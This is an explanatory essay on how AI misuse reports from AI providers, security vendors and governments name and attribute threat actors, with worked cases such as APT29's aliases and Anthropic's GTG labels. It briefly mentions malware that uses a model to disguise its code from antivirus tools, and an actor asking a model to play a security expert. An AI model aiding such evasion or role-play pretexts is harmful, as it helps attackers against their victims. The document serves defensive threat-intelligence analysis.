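# Attributing AI misuse to actors when reports use different names

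## What misuse reports contain and why one actor has several names

AI misuse reports are public accounts of people using AI systems to do harm, such as breaking into networks, running fraud schemes or tracking dissidents. Companies that run AI models, security firms, governments and the editors of incident databases write them. A report usually describes what the attackers did and to whom, lists technical traces that readers can look for in their own systems, and gives whoever was responsible a name. Each organisation picks its own names, so a reader who sees Storm-2945 in one report, UNC7005 in another and Midnight Blizzard in a third cannot tell from the names whether they refer to one group or three.

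In this field, an actor is the person, group, organisation or state that someone holds responsible for an activity. An attribution is a judgement about who the actor is. It may identify only an account, or it may identify a person, a group or a state.

### Who reports, and what each can see

An AI provider is a company that runs a model for others and can see their accounts and requests. The case studies in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) cover users of its Claude models whose operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The case studies include targets that attackers were still planning to hit, tools they were building and the languages they spoke. A provider can no longer see what an attacker does after they switch to another company's model. Without a partner's help, it also learns what happened inside a victim's network only to the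 extent that the attacker used the model for that part of the work.

Security vendors track attackers through the networks and devices that they protect or investigate, so they see attacks from the victim's side, including the malware, the stolen logins and the servers that the malware contacts. They often have to infer the use of AI from this evidence. Microsoft (2026) suspected that AI had helped write a password-stealing script it calls ChocoShell, because the code had a consistent style and full explanatory comments. Vendors also miss things on the victim's side. The security firm ReliaQuest investigated tampering with hotel Wi-Fi equipment but could not confirm how the attackers had got in, because it had too little access to the individual devices (Capraro, Vaughn and colleagues, *DNS Poisoning Tactics Expand to Hospitality Wi-Fi*).

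Google both runs the Gemini models and owns Mandiant, a company that businesses call in after a break-in. Its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) uses evidence from both.

Governments can also use intercepted communications, seized servers and informants, but they rarely publish such material, so outsiders see the conclusion without most of the evidence. Government attributions can also be the most specific. In 2014 the United States indicted five members of China's People's Liberation Army, identifying them by full name and photograph. CrowdStrike, in *Naming Names*, credits that indictment with ending the belief that nobody could attribute a cyberattack. But a government often learns what happens in a private network or an AI account only when a company reports it.

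Incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database, rely on accounts that others have published, mostly news stories. Their editors group accounts of the same event under one number and record the alleged developer, deployer and victims. The databases cover many harms besides deliberate misuse. Any actor name in them comes from the published accounts, which may or may not say how uncertain the attribution is.

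### What a name can stand for

According to CrowdStrike, some researchers in the field's early years named actors, while others named malware or particular breaches. All three kinds of name are still in use, and they look alike.

An account is the smallest unit that a report can identify, but its registered owner may not be the attacker. One extortionist whom Anthropic describes used an AI access key stolen from a victim's software supplier to attack other organisations for about three weeks. A French-speaking operator in the same set of cases used three handles, or online names: MeowSHA, frkoo and blazespider.

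An activity cluster is a set of events that an analyst has grouped because they share evidence, before anyone names who is behind them. Some of that evidence is indicators, which are technical traces such as an email address, a domain, an IP address or a file hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents). Capraro and colleagues, for instance, attributed four domains imitating Microsoft services to one operator because the domains shared registration details and appeared seconds apart in the same browsing sessions. Other evidence is techniques, which are methods such as a type of phishing. Analysts usually code these with ATT&CK, a public catalogue maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. Attackers change techniques more slowly than indicators, which they can replace in an afternoon, but unrelated attackers share techniques.

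A group is a lasting set of people to whom an analyst assigns one or more clusters. It may be a unit of a state, such as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service (SVR), or work for one. Malware and operations also have names. PROMPTFLUX, which Google identified in June 2025, is an experimental program that uses Gemini to find ways to disguise its own code from antivirus software. Readers can't tell from the name who wrote it. CaptiveCrunch is Microsoft's name for the campaign against hotel Wi-Fi.

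A name for one kind of thing can also become a name for another. Winnti is a piece of malware, and analysts grouped the break-ins that involved it under the name Winnti Group. *Hesperus is Phosphorus* (Roa, Suarez-Roman and Tapiador, 2025) recounts that several groups later turned out to have been using the same malware.

*Navigating the Trade-Offs of Cyber Attribution* (Collier and Ronis, 2023) describes three tiers of attribution that Mandiant's analysts use to get from traces to names. Tactical attribution links indicators into clusters. Operational profiling works out how skilled and organised the people behind a cluster are and what they want. Strategic attribution identifies those people or their sponsor. The other two tiers depend on the tactical work, and most security teams can do their job without strategic attribution. The paper also separates confidence from specificity. An analyst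 may be sure that the Russian state sponsored an intrusion but much less sure which Russian group carried it out. For example, according to IT Brief UK, Google had high confidence in 2026 that three phishing clusters were Russian, but only moderate confidence in tying two of them to part of a known group.

### Why names multiply

Organisations hold different evidence and cannot easily pool it. Roa and colleagues describe a usual workflow in which analysts collect observations about a break-in, connect them, and give the growing cluster an internal label that may later be published. A competitor that had no sensors on the affected machines at the time cannot check the grouping afterwards. Vendors have commercial reasons to keep their evidence private, and laws on customer data and national security prevent some sharing. One firm may see a single actor where another sees two or none, in which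 case no name in the second firm's catalogue is an exact equivalent of the first firm's name.

Some firms, including CrowdStrike, do not adopt another organisation's attribution without verifying it. In February 2021, CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, testified to a US Senate committee about the break-in at the software company SolarWinds. He referred to the activity cluster by CrowdStrike's label, StellarParticle, and did not name Russia.

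Actors also get provisional names because analysts want to warn people before they know who is responsible. Mandiant uses "UNC" (for "uncategorized") followed by a number, and Microsoft does the same with "Storm". Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, distinguishes activity clusters, temporary threat groups and formally named actors. A provisional label tends to stay in use after it has served its purpose because, as Roa and colleagues point out, it is often the only thing connecting the first report to later ones.

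Companies also rename the groups they track. Microsoft named groups after chemical elements until April 2023, when it switched to weather terms, partly because the periodic table has only 118 entries. Google inherited one set of names from Mandiant and had another from its own Threat Analysis Group, and it began replacing both in July 2026.

Roa and colleagues collected 3,287 names and used public lists of aliases (names that someone says refer to the same actor) to group them into 977 sets. Most sets (62%) contained only one name, while 2% contained fifteen or more. The number of names in a set correlated strongly with the number of public reports on the actor (0.92) and the number of vendors writing about it (0.88), so readers are most likely to come across the actors with the most names.

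### The names of APT29

APT29 is a Russian espionage group, active since at least 2008, that often targets European and NATO governments, research institutes and think tanks. The US and UK governments attribute it to the SVR. MITRE ATT&CK's *APT29* (2017) lists fourteen other names for the group, and *APT profile APT 29*, by Zettl-Schabath, Bund and colleagues, matches many of the names to the firms that use them.

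| Name | Who coined it | How it began |
|---|---|---|
| APT29 | Mandiant | Name for a group that Mandiant has tracked since at least 2014 |
| Cozy Bear | CrowdStrike | Name for a group; "Bear" stands for Russia |
| UNC2452 | FireEye, then Mandiant's owner | Provisional label for an activity cluster, December 2020 |
| Midnight Blizzard | Microsoft | Replacement for Microsoft's earlier name Nobelium, under the 2023 scheme |
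| ICE RELIC | Google | Replacement for both APT29 and ICECAP, July 2026 |

Of the names in this table, only UNC2452 began as a provisional label. FireEye introduced it on 13 December 2020 in *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims*. The attackers had hidden a backdoor in updates to Orion, a network-monitoring program, and customers installed the updates. FireEye called the actors UNC2452 and the backdoor SUNBURST. It published indicators and seventeen coded techniques. It had little evidence to tie the activity to an older group, because the attackers often used separate servers for each victim, and a second program, TEARDROP, shared no code with any malware FireEye had seen before.

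Other companies investigating the same break-in coined the names Nobelium, StellarParticle, Dark Halo and SolarStorm. In April 2021 the US and UK governments attributed it to the SVR, and their public statements included the names APT29, Cozy Bear and The Dukes. Mandiant kept using its provisional label, UNC2452. That December, *Suspected Russian Activity Targeting Government and Business Entities Around the Globe* (Jenkins, Hawley and colleagues, 2021) still referred to suspected Russian actors. According to a May 2022 note at the top of both reports, Mandiant has merged UNC2452 into APT29. The note came about seventeen months after the first report and a year after the governments' attribution. Collier and Ronis defend the delay, arguing that the label let Mandiant publish useful warnings at once and that its analysts could then take the time to test the link against their own data.

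Lists of aliases go out of date quickly. On 30 July, Google added a table to its *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026) that pairs APT29 with its newest name, ICE RELIC. MITRE last changed its APT29 entry the next day, and the entry does not include ICE RELIC.

New clusters also keep forming around Midnight Blizzard. Security Affairs' *Fake Conferences, OAuth and WhatsApp* identifies Microsoft's Storm-2945, the cluster behind CaptiveCrunch, as Google's UNC7005. Anthropic uses the label GTG-20006 for an actor it caught in the same hotel Wi-Fi activity. Microsoft classes Storm-2945 as a sub-cluster of Midnight Blizzard, and none of the three labels is simply another name for the whole group. Google keeps UNC7005 separate from a related cluster, UNC6293, whose operators are more skilled and more careful.

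Confidence in a link between two names can also change. Citizen Lab's *Russian Government-Linked Social Engineering Targets App-Specific Passwords* (2025) reports that in June 2025 Google linked UNC6293 to APT29 with low confidence. By the summer of 2026, Google's confidence was moderate. Google's *Suspected Attribution* uses the labels "Confirmed", "Suspected" for high or moderate confidence, and "Possible Association" for low confidence, but a plain list of aliases doesn't show these differences.

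### False splits and false merges

Someone who combines reports can make two kinds of mistake. One is a false split, which treats one actor as two. Mandiant had left open whether UNC2452 and APT29 were the same group, but a reader in 2021 who took the two labels for two actors would have split it. That reader's file on APT29 would have lacked the SolarWinds break-in, probably the most important thing then known about the group, and the file on UNC2452 would have had no history before 2020. The reader would also have counted too many Russian groups, especially because Mandiant was tracking some of APT29's phishing of diplomats under two further labels, UNC2652 and UNC2542, which it merged into the group only in April 2022. Security Solutions Media's *UNC2452 attacks traced back to Russian espionage group* (2022) quotes Mandiant as saying that merging UNC2452 into APT29 "significantly expands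 our knowledge of APT29".

A false merge treats two actors as one, which would have been an easy mistake to make with the hotel Wi-Fi campaign. In July 2026 Capraro and colleagues reported that attackers had taken over Wi-Fi gateways at hotels and conference centres and were sending guests to counterfeit Microsoft pages. Their key points said the methods resembled those of APT28, a Russian military intelligence group that Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard. Later in the report they declined to attribute the campaign, because they had found no shared servers or code. About a week later Microsoft attributed it to a different actor, Storm-2945, while acknowledging that it resembled Forest Blizzard's hijacking of home and office routers, which *SOHO router compromise leads to DNS hijacking and adversary-in-the-middle attacks* (2026) describes. Microsoft based its attribution on technical similarities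 to an earlier Midnight Blizzard sub-cluster and on how the attackers extracted email, approached victims through messaging apps and chose whom to target.

A reader who took the resemblance to APT28 as an identification would have attributed the campaign to that group. After adding Microsoft's report, the same reader would have attributed one campaign to both groups and had a reason to treat all their aliases as names for a single actor. The combined profile would describe neither group accurately, and it would blame one intelligence service for the other's work. Roa and colleagues found this kind of error in public alias data, where one mistaken entry joined these same two groups.

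Analysts who try to avoid merging different actors are more likely to leave one actor split across several names, and the reverse is also true. Collier and Ronis warn that too high a bar for merging clusters leaves defenders slow to deal with serious threats, and they cite Winnti as a name that careless merging made meaningless. A false merge is usually harder to repair than a missed one, because separating two files means reviewing every event and deciding which actor it belongs to, while joining them takes one new link.

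Proposals for linking reports differ on whether organisations should adopt one set of names or keep their own and publish translations. They also differ on whether a link should be a yes-or-no entry or a probability estimated from the evidence. Some would link incidents by what happened in them, without including the actor.

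## How AI providers identify and name the actors they ban

An AI provider's investigation starts with an account that has broken its rules. The provider then has to find out who the user is and what else they are doing. *Threat Intelligence*, Anthropic's web page about its investigators, lists six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. Investigators attribute activity only "where the evidence allows", so the company can ban an account without knowing who was behind it.

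### From a suspicious request to a ban

Providers screen requests with classifiers, programs that flag signs of misuse. In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application about altering the chikungunya virus. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Other investigations begin with a tip. OpenAI told Anthropic about repeat offenders on its own platform, and Anthropic then found an account mass-producing Kenyan political posts. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, alerted Anthropic to a Russian speaker in the Central African Republic who was writing propaganda for a local radio station.

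Investigators next look for other accounts that belong to the same operation. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news, using a program that always asked for 15 headlines, 3 stories and 15 image descriptions at a time. Anthropic expects the person to open new accounts, so it has built detectors based on the operation's habits. Sometimes many people share one account instead. Anthropic traced another virus-research application to a reseller whose account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, so an investigator who treated that account as one actor would have merged them all.

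OpenAI also groups accounts by what their users do. Its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes looking for patterns in an actor's behaviour instead of judging single exchanges with a model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) adds that threat activity seldom stays on one platform, so investigators compare an account's output with social media posts, websites and other companies' reports.

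OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes one overlap that the company accepted as evidence of a link and one that it did not. OpenAI had banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, probably in China, whose users wrote posts attacking American tariffs and technology policy. A second set of X accounts, which falsely claimed that ChatGPT had exposed their data, repeatedly supported the X accounts that published these posts. Accounts from both sets quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours of each other, and all the accounts that quoted it dated from late 2025 and had few or no followers. OpenAI judged that the two sets were likely part of one network. One X account in the network had also posted images of the Philippine president that an earlier Chinese operation had used, but OpenAI called this insufficient to connect the two operations.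 Shared images are weaker evidence than repeated mutual promotion, which is unlikely between unconnected accounts, because anyone can copy an image.

Once investigators have mapped the accounts, the provider bans them, but the operation may continue. According to Anthropic, the people behind the chikungunya platform were using Claude again within days. A consultant used Claude to build a phone-surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service but designed it to run on local models, so the ban did not affect it. People who return after a ban often use new email and IP addresses, so the provider has to work out again whether it is dealing with the same actor.

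Providers publish some of their evidence and share more with other companies and governments. After banning a Chinese studio that ran fake dating apps, Anthropic published several domains and other indicators, but it gave the studio's app-store identities only to Apple and Google. In five cases involving biological research, it withheld the names of the institutions and countries. Outside analysts trying to match these cases with other reports therefore have less evidence than the provider's partners.

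### What an account can reveal

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Registration details, such as an email address or phone number | A link to other activity in which the same detail appears | People register with throwaway addresses and foreign phone numbers |
| IP address | A location, or a connection shared by several accounts | VPNs hide locations, and a reseller's unrelated customers can share an address |
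| Payment | A cardholder, or one payer behind many accounts | Resellers pay with stolen or virtual cards |
| Language of the instructions | A language in which the operator is comfortable | Many unrelated actors share a language, and some speakers live abroad |
| Working hours | A likely time zone, or an office routine | Automated agents keep sending requests while their owners are away |
| Requests | Aims, targets, tools and remarks about the operator's own job | Operators lie about who they are |
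| Uploaded files | Employers, clients and internal instructions | Files can be stolen, forged or boastful |

The language of the prompts is more useful for identifying an actor than the language of the output, because a model can write in languages that its user does not know. The operators in both of OpenAI's June 2026 cases wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and asked for posts in English. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking actor who knew no Arabic but used Claude to hold recruitment conversations in Syrian dialect.

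A provider's evidence differs from a vendor's because it includes users' requests and files. Three Iranian operations reached Claude through VPNs and foreign phone numbers, which should have hidden them. But their operators repeatedly mentioned their locations, institutions and jobs, and they produced documents with the institutions' names in the footers. Anthropic then found public sources that confirmed some of the individuals' roles. In another case, an operator had given Claude a file of standing instructions that named senior United Arab Emirates officials as the intended readers of the work.

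Providers still need to check what operators write about themselves. An actor who used Anthropic's model to draft a proposal for an anti-torpedo weapon claimed to be a manufacturer in the American defence sector. Anthropic concluded that the actor was associated with a Chinese manufacturer hoping to sell to China's navy. A team in Russia designing attack drones claimed to have funding from the Ministry of Defence. Anthropic could not verify this and judged the team to be freelancers, not a state body. Eight of the team's nine accounts had done only ordinary freelance work.

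Providers can identify actors more specifically when they have better evidence. The operators of one of OpenAI's two June 2026 clusters had ChatGPT edit their work reports and uploaded another report about their strategy. OpenAI concluded that they were likely a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. For the tariffs cluster, OpenAI's evidence was vocabulary typical of China's police system and a request for content that would benefit China. It judged that those accounts were likely serving the Communist Party's interests but could not establish which institution the operators belonged to.

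### Whose names providers use

Anthropic gives actors it has seen abusing AI internal labels that begin with GTG, for Generative Threat Group. A "group" can be one person or people from several organizations. GTG-54006 is one person in Bangladesh, while GTG-34001 covers people working for three Iranian propaganda institutions. GTG-14021 covers a Chinese city's cyber police unit, a police academy student and a local state security bureau.

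The first digit seems to stand for a country, although Anthropic does not explain it. In the 2026 report, numbers that start with 1 belong to actors in China, 2 to Russian operations and 3 to Iranian ones. There is at least one exception, the Russian operation in the Central African Republic, which is GTG-04001. The digit does not mean that Anthropic found a government responsible, since the fake dating apps are GTG-15001.

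The format of Anthropic's GTG numbers has also changed. Anthropic (2025) used four digits for a criminal operation, GTG-2002. *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) introduced a Chinese group as GTG-1002, which is apparently the GTG-10002 of the 2026 report. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* still uses the shorter number. A search for one form will miss the other. Outside catalogues can also be incomplete. Malpedia, an online library of reports on malware and attackers, lists 37 GTG numbers for the September 2026 report in its entry *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), but omits GTG-20006, which Anthropic connects with Midnight Blizzard.

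OpenAI uses vendors' names where its evidence overlaps with their reports. For influence operations, it often coins a name for the operation rather than for the people running it. OpenAI's *Operation “Nine–emdash Line”* (2025) explains that the name combines the nine-dash line, which marks China's claims in the South China Sea, with the em-dashes in the operation's AI-written posts. The accounts behind those posts looked somewhat like Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese operation, but OpenAI found no technical links. Giving the new activity its own name avoided treating the two as one operation when the evidence didn't support that. Other coined names include "Trolling Stone", "Fish Food" and, for the June 2026 clusters, "Data Center Bandwagon" and "Tech and Tariffs". These names are easy to remember but don't identify who was responsible. OpenAI sometimes uses a description instead. Its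 *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) introduces a cluster of accounts by their origin and by the organisation they promoted, the International Burke Institute.

Google reports misuse of Gemini under the names its analysts already use for the actors behind break-ins, so readers can look up each actor's earlier history. In May 2026 Google described UNC2814 asking Gemini to play a security expert, APT27 using it to build software for what was probably an anonymising network, and APT45 sending it thousands of prompts about known software flaws. To use these names, Google must be able to match Gemini users with attackers it knows from elsewhere. TechInformed's *Google disrupts Gemini model extraction attempts* reports that the company had found both direct and indirect links between them. Where it has no established name, Google uses a description, such as a suspected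 Chinese actor that targeted a Japanese technology firm.

These names have also changed. Two months after the May report, Google renamed UNC2814 as DARK CASTLE, APT27 as SHORE CASTLE and APT45 as GRASS NEPTUNE. CASTLE stands for China and NEPTUNE for North Korea. The label UNC2814 did not indicate a country, so its new name adds an attribution to China.

Microsoft followed its usual naming scheme when it reported the AI-assisted attacks on hotel Wi-Fi. It gave separate names to the actor, the campaign and each of the main tools, so readers can more easily tell which of them a piece of evidence concerns. But Microsoft was writing as a security vendor about attacks on networks and devices, so the report does not show how it would name people banned from one of its own AI services.

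### GTG-20006 and Midnight Blizzard

The actor GTG-20006 used Claude to build malware, run phishing campaigns and sort stolen data. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations that the actor had targeted, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and drone manufacturers. One of its operators was a Russian speaker with the handle JackPoterz. Anthropic writes that its attribution "is consistent with public reporting linking the actor to Midnight Blizzard".

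This means that Anthropic's evidence fits the link but may not be enough to establish it. The company gives no level of confidence, does not mention the SVR in this case and does not say who employs JackPoterz. A contractor working for Russian intelligence would also fit the evidence. Anthropic is less careful elsewhere in the report, where it puts the case under the heading "Russian espionage" and refers to "a state espionage operator". Quoting only those phrases would make the attribution sound firmer than it is.

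Attributing these Claude accounts to the SVR depends on three judgements by different organisations, and the attribution doesn't hold if any of them is wrong. Anthropic connects the accounts with the hotel Wi-Fi campaign. Microsoft places the actor behind that campaign, Storm-2945, inside Midnight Blizzard. The US and UK governments attribute Midnight Blizzard to the SVR.

The connection with the hotel campaign looks strong. Anthropic says it saw GTG-20006 use the method described in Microsoft's CaptiveCrunch report. Both companies describe attackers who tampered with DNS, the system that translates web addresses into IP addresses, to redirect hotel guests and trick them into installing malware. Both also describe Windows malware that blocks security updates. Anthropic lists a program called CloudSyncSvc, and Microsoft found malware posing as a "Cloud Sync Service" that its operators controlled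 from a panel called CloudSync Console. The companies do not say that these are the same program, and the attackers chose the name because it sounds ordinary, but a coincidence seems unlikely given the other similarities.

But the two reports are not independent. Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for helping with its investigation, without saying what either had contributed. About six weeks later, Anthropic wrote that its attribution was consistent with public reporting, some of which may have relied on evidence from Anthropic. Counting the two companies as independent sources would overstate the evidence for the link.

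Anthropic also holds GTG-20006 responsible for stealing more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority, an intrusion that Microsoft's report does not cover. That intrusion belongs in a record of Midnight Blizzard's activity only if Anthropic was right to group it with the hotel activity.

### One email address in two investigations

OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts whose users wrote phishing emails and worked on malware. The company found that their activity overlapped with what the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity had reported under the names UNK_DROPPITCH and UTA0388, respectively. At least one email address used to register an account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. The users worked in Chinese, and their targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American universities and think tanks,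 and groups critical of the Chinese Communist Party. Some details of the users' code matched malware that Volexity calls GOVERSHELL and Proofpoint calls HealthKick.

The email address is probably the best of this evidence, because many groups write in Chinese and take an interest in Taiwan, but usually only one person or team controls a mailbox. However, while OpenAI could see the registration, the word "reportedly" indicates that it relied on someone else's report of the phishing. An attacker who had taken over another person's mailbox could produce the same match, although the similar code makes that less likely. The address also links only the account registered with it to the phishing, and OpenAI doesn't explain how it tied the other accounts in the cluster to that one.

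OpenAI says that the ChatGPT users "overlapped" with UNK_DROPPITCH and UTA0388. It does not say that they made up the whole of either group, or that the two groups are the same. Someone compiling a list of aliases might still enter the names as equivalents because they appear side by side in OpenAI's report. OpenAI also found "hallmarks" of operations that serve Chinese intelligence requirements. That wording indicates who would want the results, but not whether the users were officials, contractors or people hoping to sell what they stole.

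OpenAI disabled the accounts and shared indicators with other companies. The users had also looked into automating their phishing with DeepSeek, a Chinese company's model, but OpenAI could not confirm whether they did so.

### Several criminals under one number

GTG-50014 covers several clusters of accounts that Anthropic suspects belong to affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it unless the victim pays. One of them, a French speaker known as frkoo, used ten rented servers to search 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and access keys. Another suspected affiliate broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. An attacker in a third set of break-ins claimed to have collected rewards for reporting security flaws to two companies they had also extorted.

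Anthropic concludes from the affiliates' approaches and objectives that they belong to "the same overall operation", though it acknowledges that they appear disparate and have their own tools and routines. This is weak evidence for such a firm conclusion, because many criminals steal login details, copy customer databases and demand money, and Anthropic itself points out that they did so before AI. Shared infrastructure would have been stronger evidence. Anthropic published Telegram group numbers, storage locations and IP addresses from these cases, but it doesn't say whether different operators shared any of them.

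The evidence about frkoo as an individual is more concrete, because frkoo was careless. They exposed the IP address of one of their servers, leaked the credentials of several Telegram bots and registered a domain that imitated the French national police. An analyst could use these traces to recognise frkoo in another company's report, but not to recognise the other affiliates. Even if everyone under GTG-50014 does work with ShinyHunters, crediting frkoo with the theft from the software company's customers would be a false merge.

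News coverage can omit the qualifiers that remain in a provider's attribution. In its summary of the cases, CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* refers to "affiliates of the ShinyHunters crime collective", leaving out Anthropic's word "suspected".

### Two students and no named sponsor

Anthropic learned more about the individuals behind GTG-10007 than about any employer. The operators spoke Chinese and probably lived in Changsha, in Hunan province. Anthropic identified two of them as undergraduates in the School of Computer and Communication Engineering at a university in the province. One had interned at the Chinese security company Sangfor and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin. Anthropic doesn't publish their names or explain how it identified them.

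Anthropic calls the activity espionage but does not name a government agency as the sponsor. Some evidence points towards a state, since the group scouted foreign government networks on several continents and collected military documents that matched the priorities of state intelligence. But the operators carried out hands-on intrusions only against victims inside China, which is an odd choice for a foreign intelligence operation. Anthropic's account does not settle whether a state was behind the activity. The operators might have been contractors, or students building a portfolio and hoping to sell what they found.

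Collier and Ronis's distinction between confidence and specificity applies here. Where two operators study is a very specific detail, but a reader learns little from it about who, if anyone, gave them orders. Anthropic described several operators, two of whom were undergraduates, but CyberScoop summarised the case as "two Chinese undergraduates who ran an automated exploit foundry". Later in the same article, CyberScoop attributes only part of the work to the undergraduates. A database editor who copied the summary would wrongly record a group of two.

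### What a stated confidence applies to

Anthropic gives confidence levels for some of its judgements in the September 2026 report, but these levels often apply to a narrower question than a reader might assume.

| Label | Judgement | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-84002 | UAE government officials were connected to an influence operation | High |
| GTG-34007 | Two surveillance units were associated with Iran's paramilitary domestic security bodies | High |
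| GTG-14022 | Two clusters of accounts belonged to the same actor | High |
| GTG-14022 | The actor was a contractor with government clients, not a state body | Medium |
| GTG-14010 | The actor was a contractor for Chinese state security, not a state security body | Low |

The actor GTG-14010 used Claude to recruit informants in Syria. Anthropic states without qualification that the operation was aligned with the Chinese government, and has low confidence only about whether a contractor or an agency carried it out. A database with a single confidence field would show "low" beside China for this case, and would need to hold two different answers in that field for GTG-14022.

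Many of the judgements have no level. For the anti-torpedo proposal, GTG-17001, Anthropic writes that it cannot attribute the work to a specific entity, but it also assesses that the actor was associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer. These statements are compatible because the first is about a particular organisation and the second is about a type of organisation. Someone who recorded only the first would file the case as unattributed and lose the link to the Chinese defence industry.

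In commercial operations, the company doing the work may be easier to identify than the customer paying for it. Anthropic connected about 70 fake news sites to a single account through their shared hosting, and traced the account to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The sites supported different political sides in different countries, and many of their articles favoured the government of the Democratic Republic of Congo. Anthropic could not confirm who had commissioned the work and found no evidence that any government had directed it. Anthropic also identified a single operator in Bangladesh whose fake news consistently favoured the Awami League, but found no proof that the party had directed or paid for it.

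## One naming standard, or translation tables between names

In June 2025 Microsoft and CrowdStrike announced that they had matched their names for more than 80 actors. CrowdStrike added that a single standard for the whole industry "is not practical and may not be possible". Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, disagreed. In Just Security's *Call Them What They Are*, they welcomed the matching but called for one public set of names that no vendor owns.

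### The case for one standard

Easterly and Martin think names like Fancy Bear and Volt Typhoon hide from the public who is responsible and make dangerous people sound glamorous. Headlines used "Fancy Bear" for the Russian intelligence officers who broke into the Democratic National Committee in 2016. The public learned the name "Volt Typhoon" for hackers from China's army who broke into American infrastructure so that they could disrupt it in a crisis over Taiwan. Where the attribution is clear, Easterly and Martin want reports to say "China" or "Russia".

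Similar names can also suggest a relationship that doesn't exist. Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon sound related, but Salt Typhoon spies on telecommunications companies while Volt Typhoon prepares to disrupt infrastructure, and the two threats need different responses. Easterly and Martin blame marketing, since a memorable name advertises the firm that coined it. Google's Luke McNamara partly agreed, telling Lyons for an opinion piece in The Register that security companies had wanted their own names for marketing, but that differences in what each company can see mattered more.

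Some security chiefs avoid the names. The Wall Street Journal's *Cyber Cops Have a Problem* quotes Rinki Sethi, who has held senior security jobs at Twitter and Walmart, as saying she would never use them in a board meeting. Instead, she describes what the group is or does.

Easterly and Martin argue that a common system is possible. NATO has shared designations for aircraft and missiles, doctors record illnesses with the International Classification of Diseases, and allied intelligence services often agree on names for the threats they discuss. They think the industry and policymakers lack the will. They want governments to attribute attacks faster, so that an official name is in use before a vendor's name catches on. Programmes for sharing threat information between companies and governments could adopt the standard names and reward members for using them. Governments could also encourage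 the names through public contracts, insurers through their criteria for cyber cover, and regulators through the security labels planned for consumer devices.

Easterly and Martin do not say how their standard would distinguish groups from the same country. Their own example is Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon, which are both Chinese, so calling each of them "China" would remove the distinction they want the public to understand. CrowdStrike defends codenames because several distinct groups may work for one agency, such as China's Ministry of State Security. Easterly and Martin also mock a headline that blamed Scattered Spider for the 2025 attack on the British retailer Marks & Spencer, but nobody yet knew whether that group was responsible, and a plainer name would not have changed that.

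Governments have not always been clearer than vendors. *'Forest Blizzard' vs 'Fancy Bear'* (Satter and Vicens, 2025) describes a US government report on hacking around the 2016 election that caused confusion by listing 48 nicknames, some for groups and some for malicious programs.

### The MISP rules for new names

MISP is an open-source platform on which organisations exchange information about threats. The project's proposed standard, *Recommendations on Naming Threat Actors* (Dulaunoy and Bourmeau, 2024), requires analysts to check existing names first and reuse one if it already refers to their actor. A new name must be a single, unique word that is not in a dictionary and uses only basic ASCII characters. It must not come from the attacker's tools or techniques, because names like Turla can mean either a group or a piece of malware. Dulaunoy and Bourmeau approve of APT-1 and TA-505.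 They reject ShadyRAT, which confuses a group with its tool, and Group 3, which is too common a phrase to search for.

They also recommend an open registry that records when each actor was named and lets anyone look up an actor or register a new one. *Introducing the MISP Threat Actor Naming Standard* (2024) adds that the project wants people to reuse identifiers from existing databases, including UUIDs, which are long codes that software generates to be unique.

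This would make reports easier to search, but it would not give Easterly and Martin what they want, because the public learns nothing about China from the name "APT-1". It would also require most large vendors to abandon their naming schemes. Midnight Blizzard, Cozy Bear and ICE RELIC, for example, are all pairs of dictionary words.

The rule on reuse is harder to follow than the rules on spelling. Dulaunoy and Bourmeau don't explain how an analyst should establish that two actors match, and another company often holds the evidence needed. A firm like CrowdStrike, which verifies other organisations' attributions before accepting them, could not follow the rule without seeing that evidence. Roa and colleagues think the industry might agree on a naming convention but, for this reason, would find it very hard to adopt.

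### An earlier attempt with malware

Antivirus companies also gave the same virus different names. In the early 1990s, a group of researchers called CARO published a naming convention that influenced later schemes. But according to Roa and colleagues, researchers still need special software to reconcile different companies' labels.

In 2005 the US government's computer emergency team and MITRE tried assigning each major threat a neutral number instead. In the procedure Kuo and Beck (2005) describe in *The Common Malware Enumeration (CME) initiative*, a company that found a major new threat would submit a sample. An automated system would issue a number, such as CME-555, and send the sample to the other participants. Companies would keep their own names and add the number, so a customer could see that NewOutbreak.A!M-555 in one product and OldFamily.CC!M-555 in another meant the same outbreak.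 After issuing a number, the system would wait two hours before automatically issuing another, while participants decided whether further samples belonged to the first threat.

Some researchers doubted that the scheme could keep up. Vesselin Bontchev, an antivirus researcher, told eWeek that it was "impossible to achieve". MITRE had modelled it on an existing catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and by his count 73% of vulnerabilities had no number in that catalogue. The scheme did not last long, but MITRE's *Common Malware Enumeration (CME™)* attributes this to a change in malware. In late 2006 malware shifted from widespread outbreaks to smaller, targeted attacks, so the public had less need for common identifiers, and MITRE moved the work into a project for describing malware's attributes.

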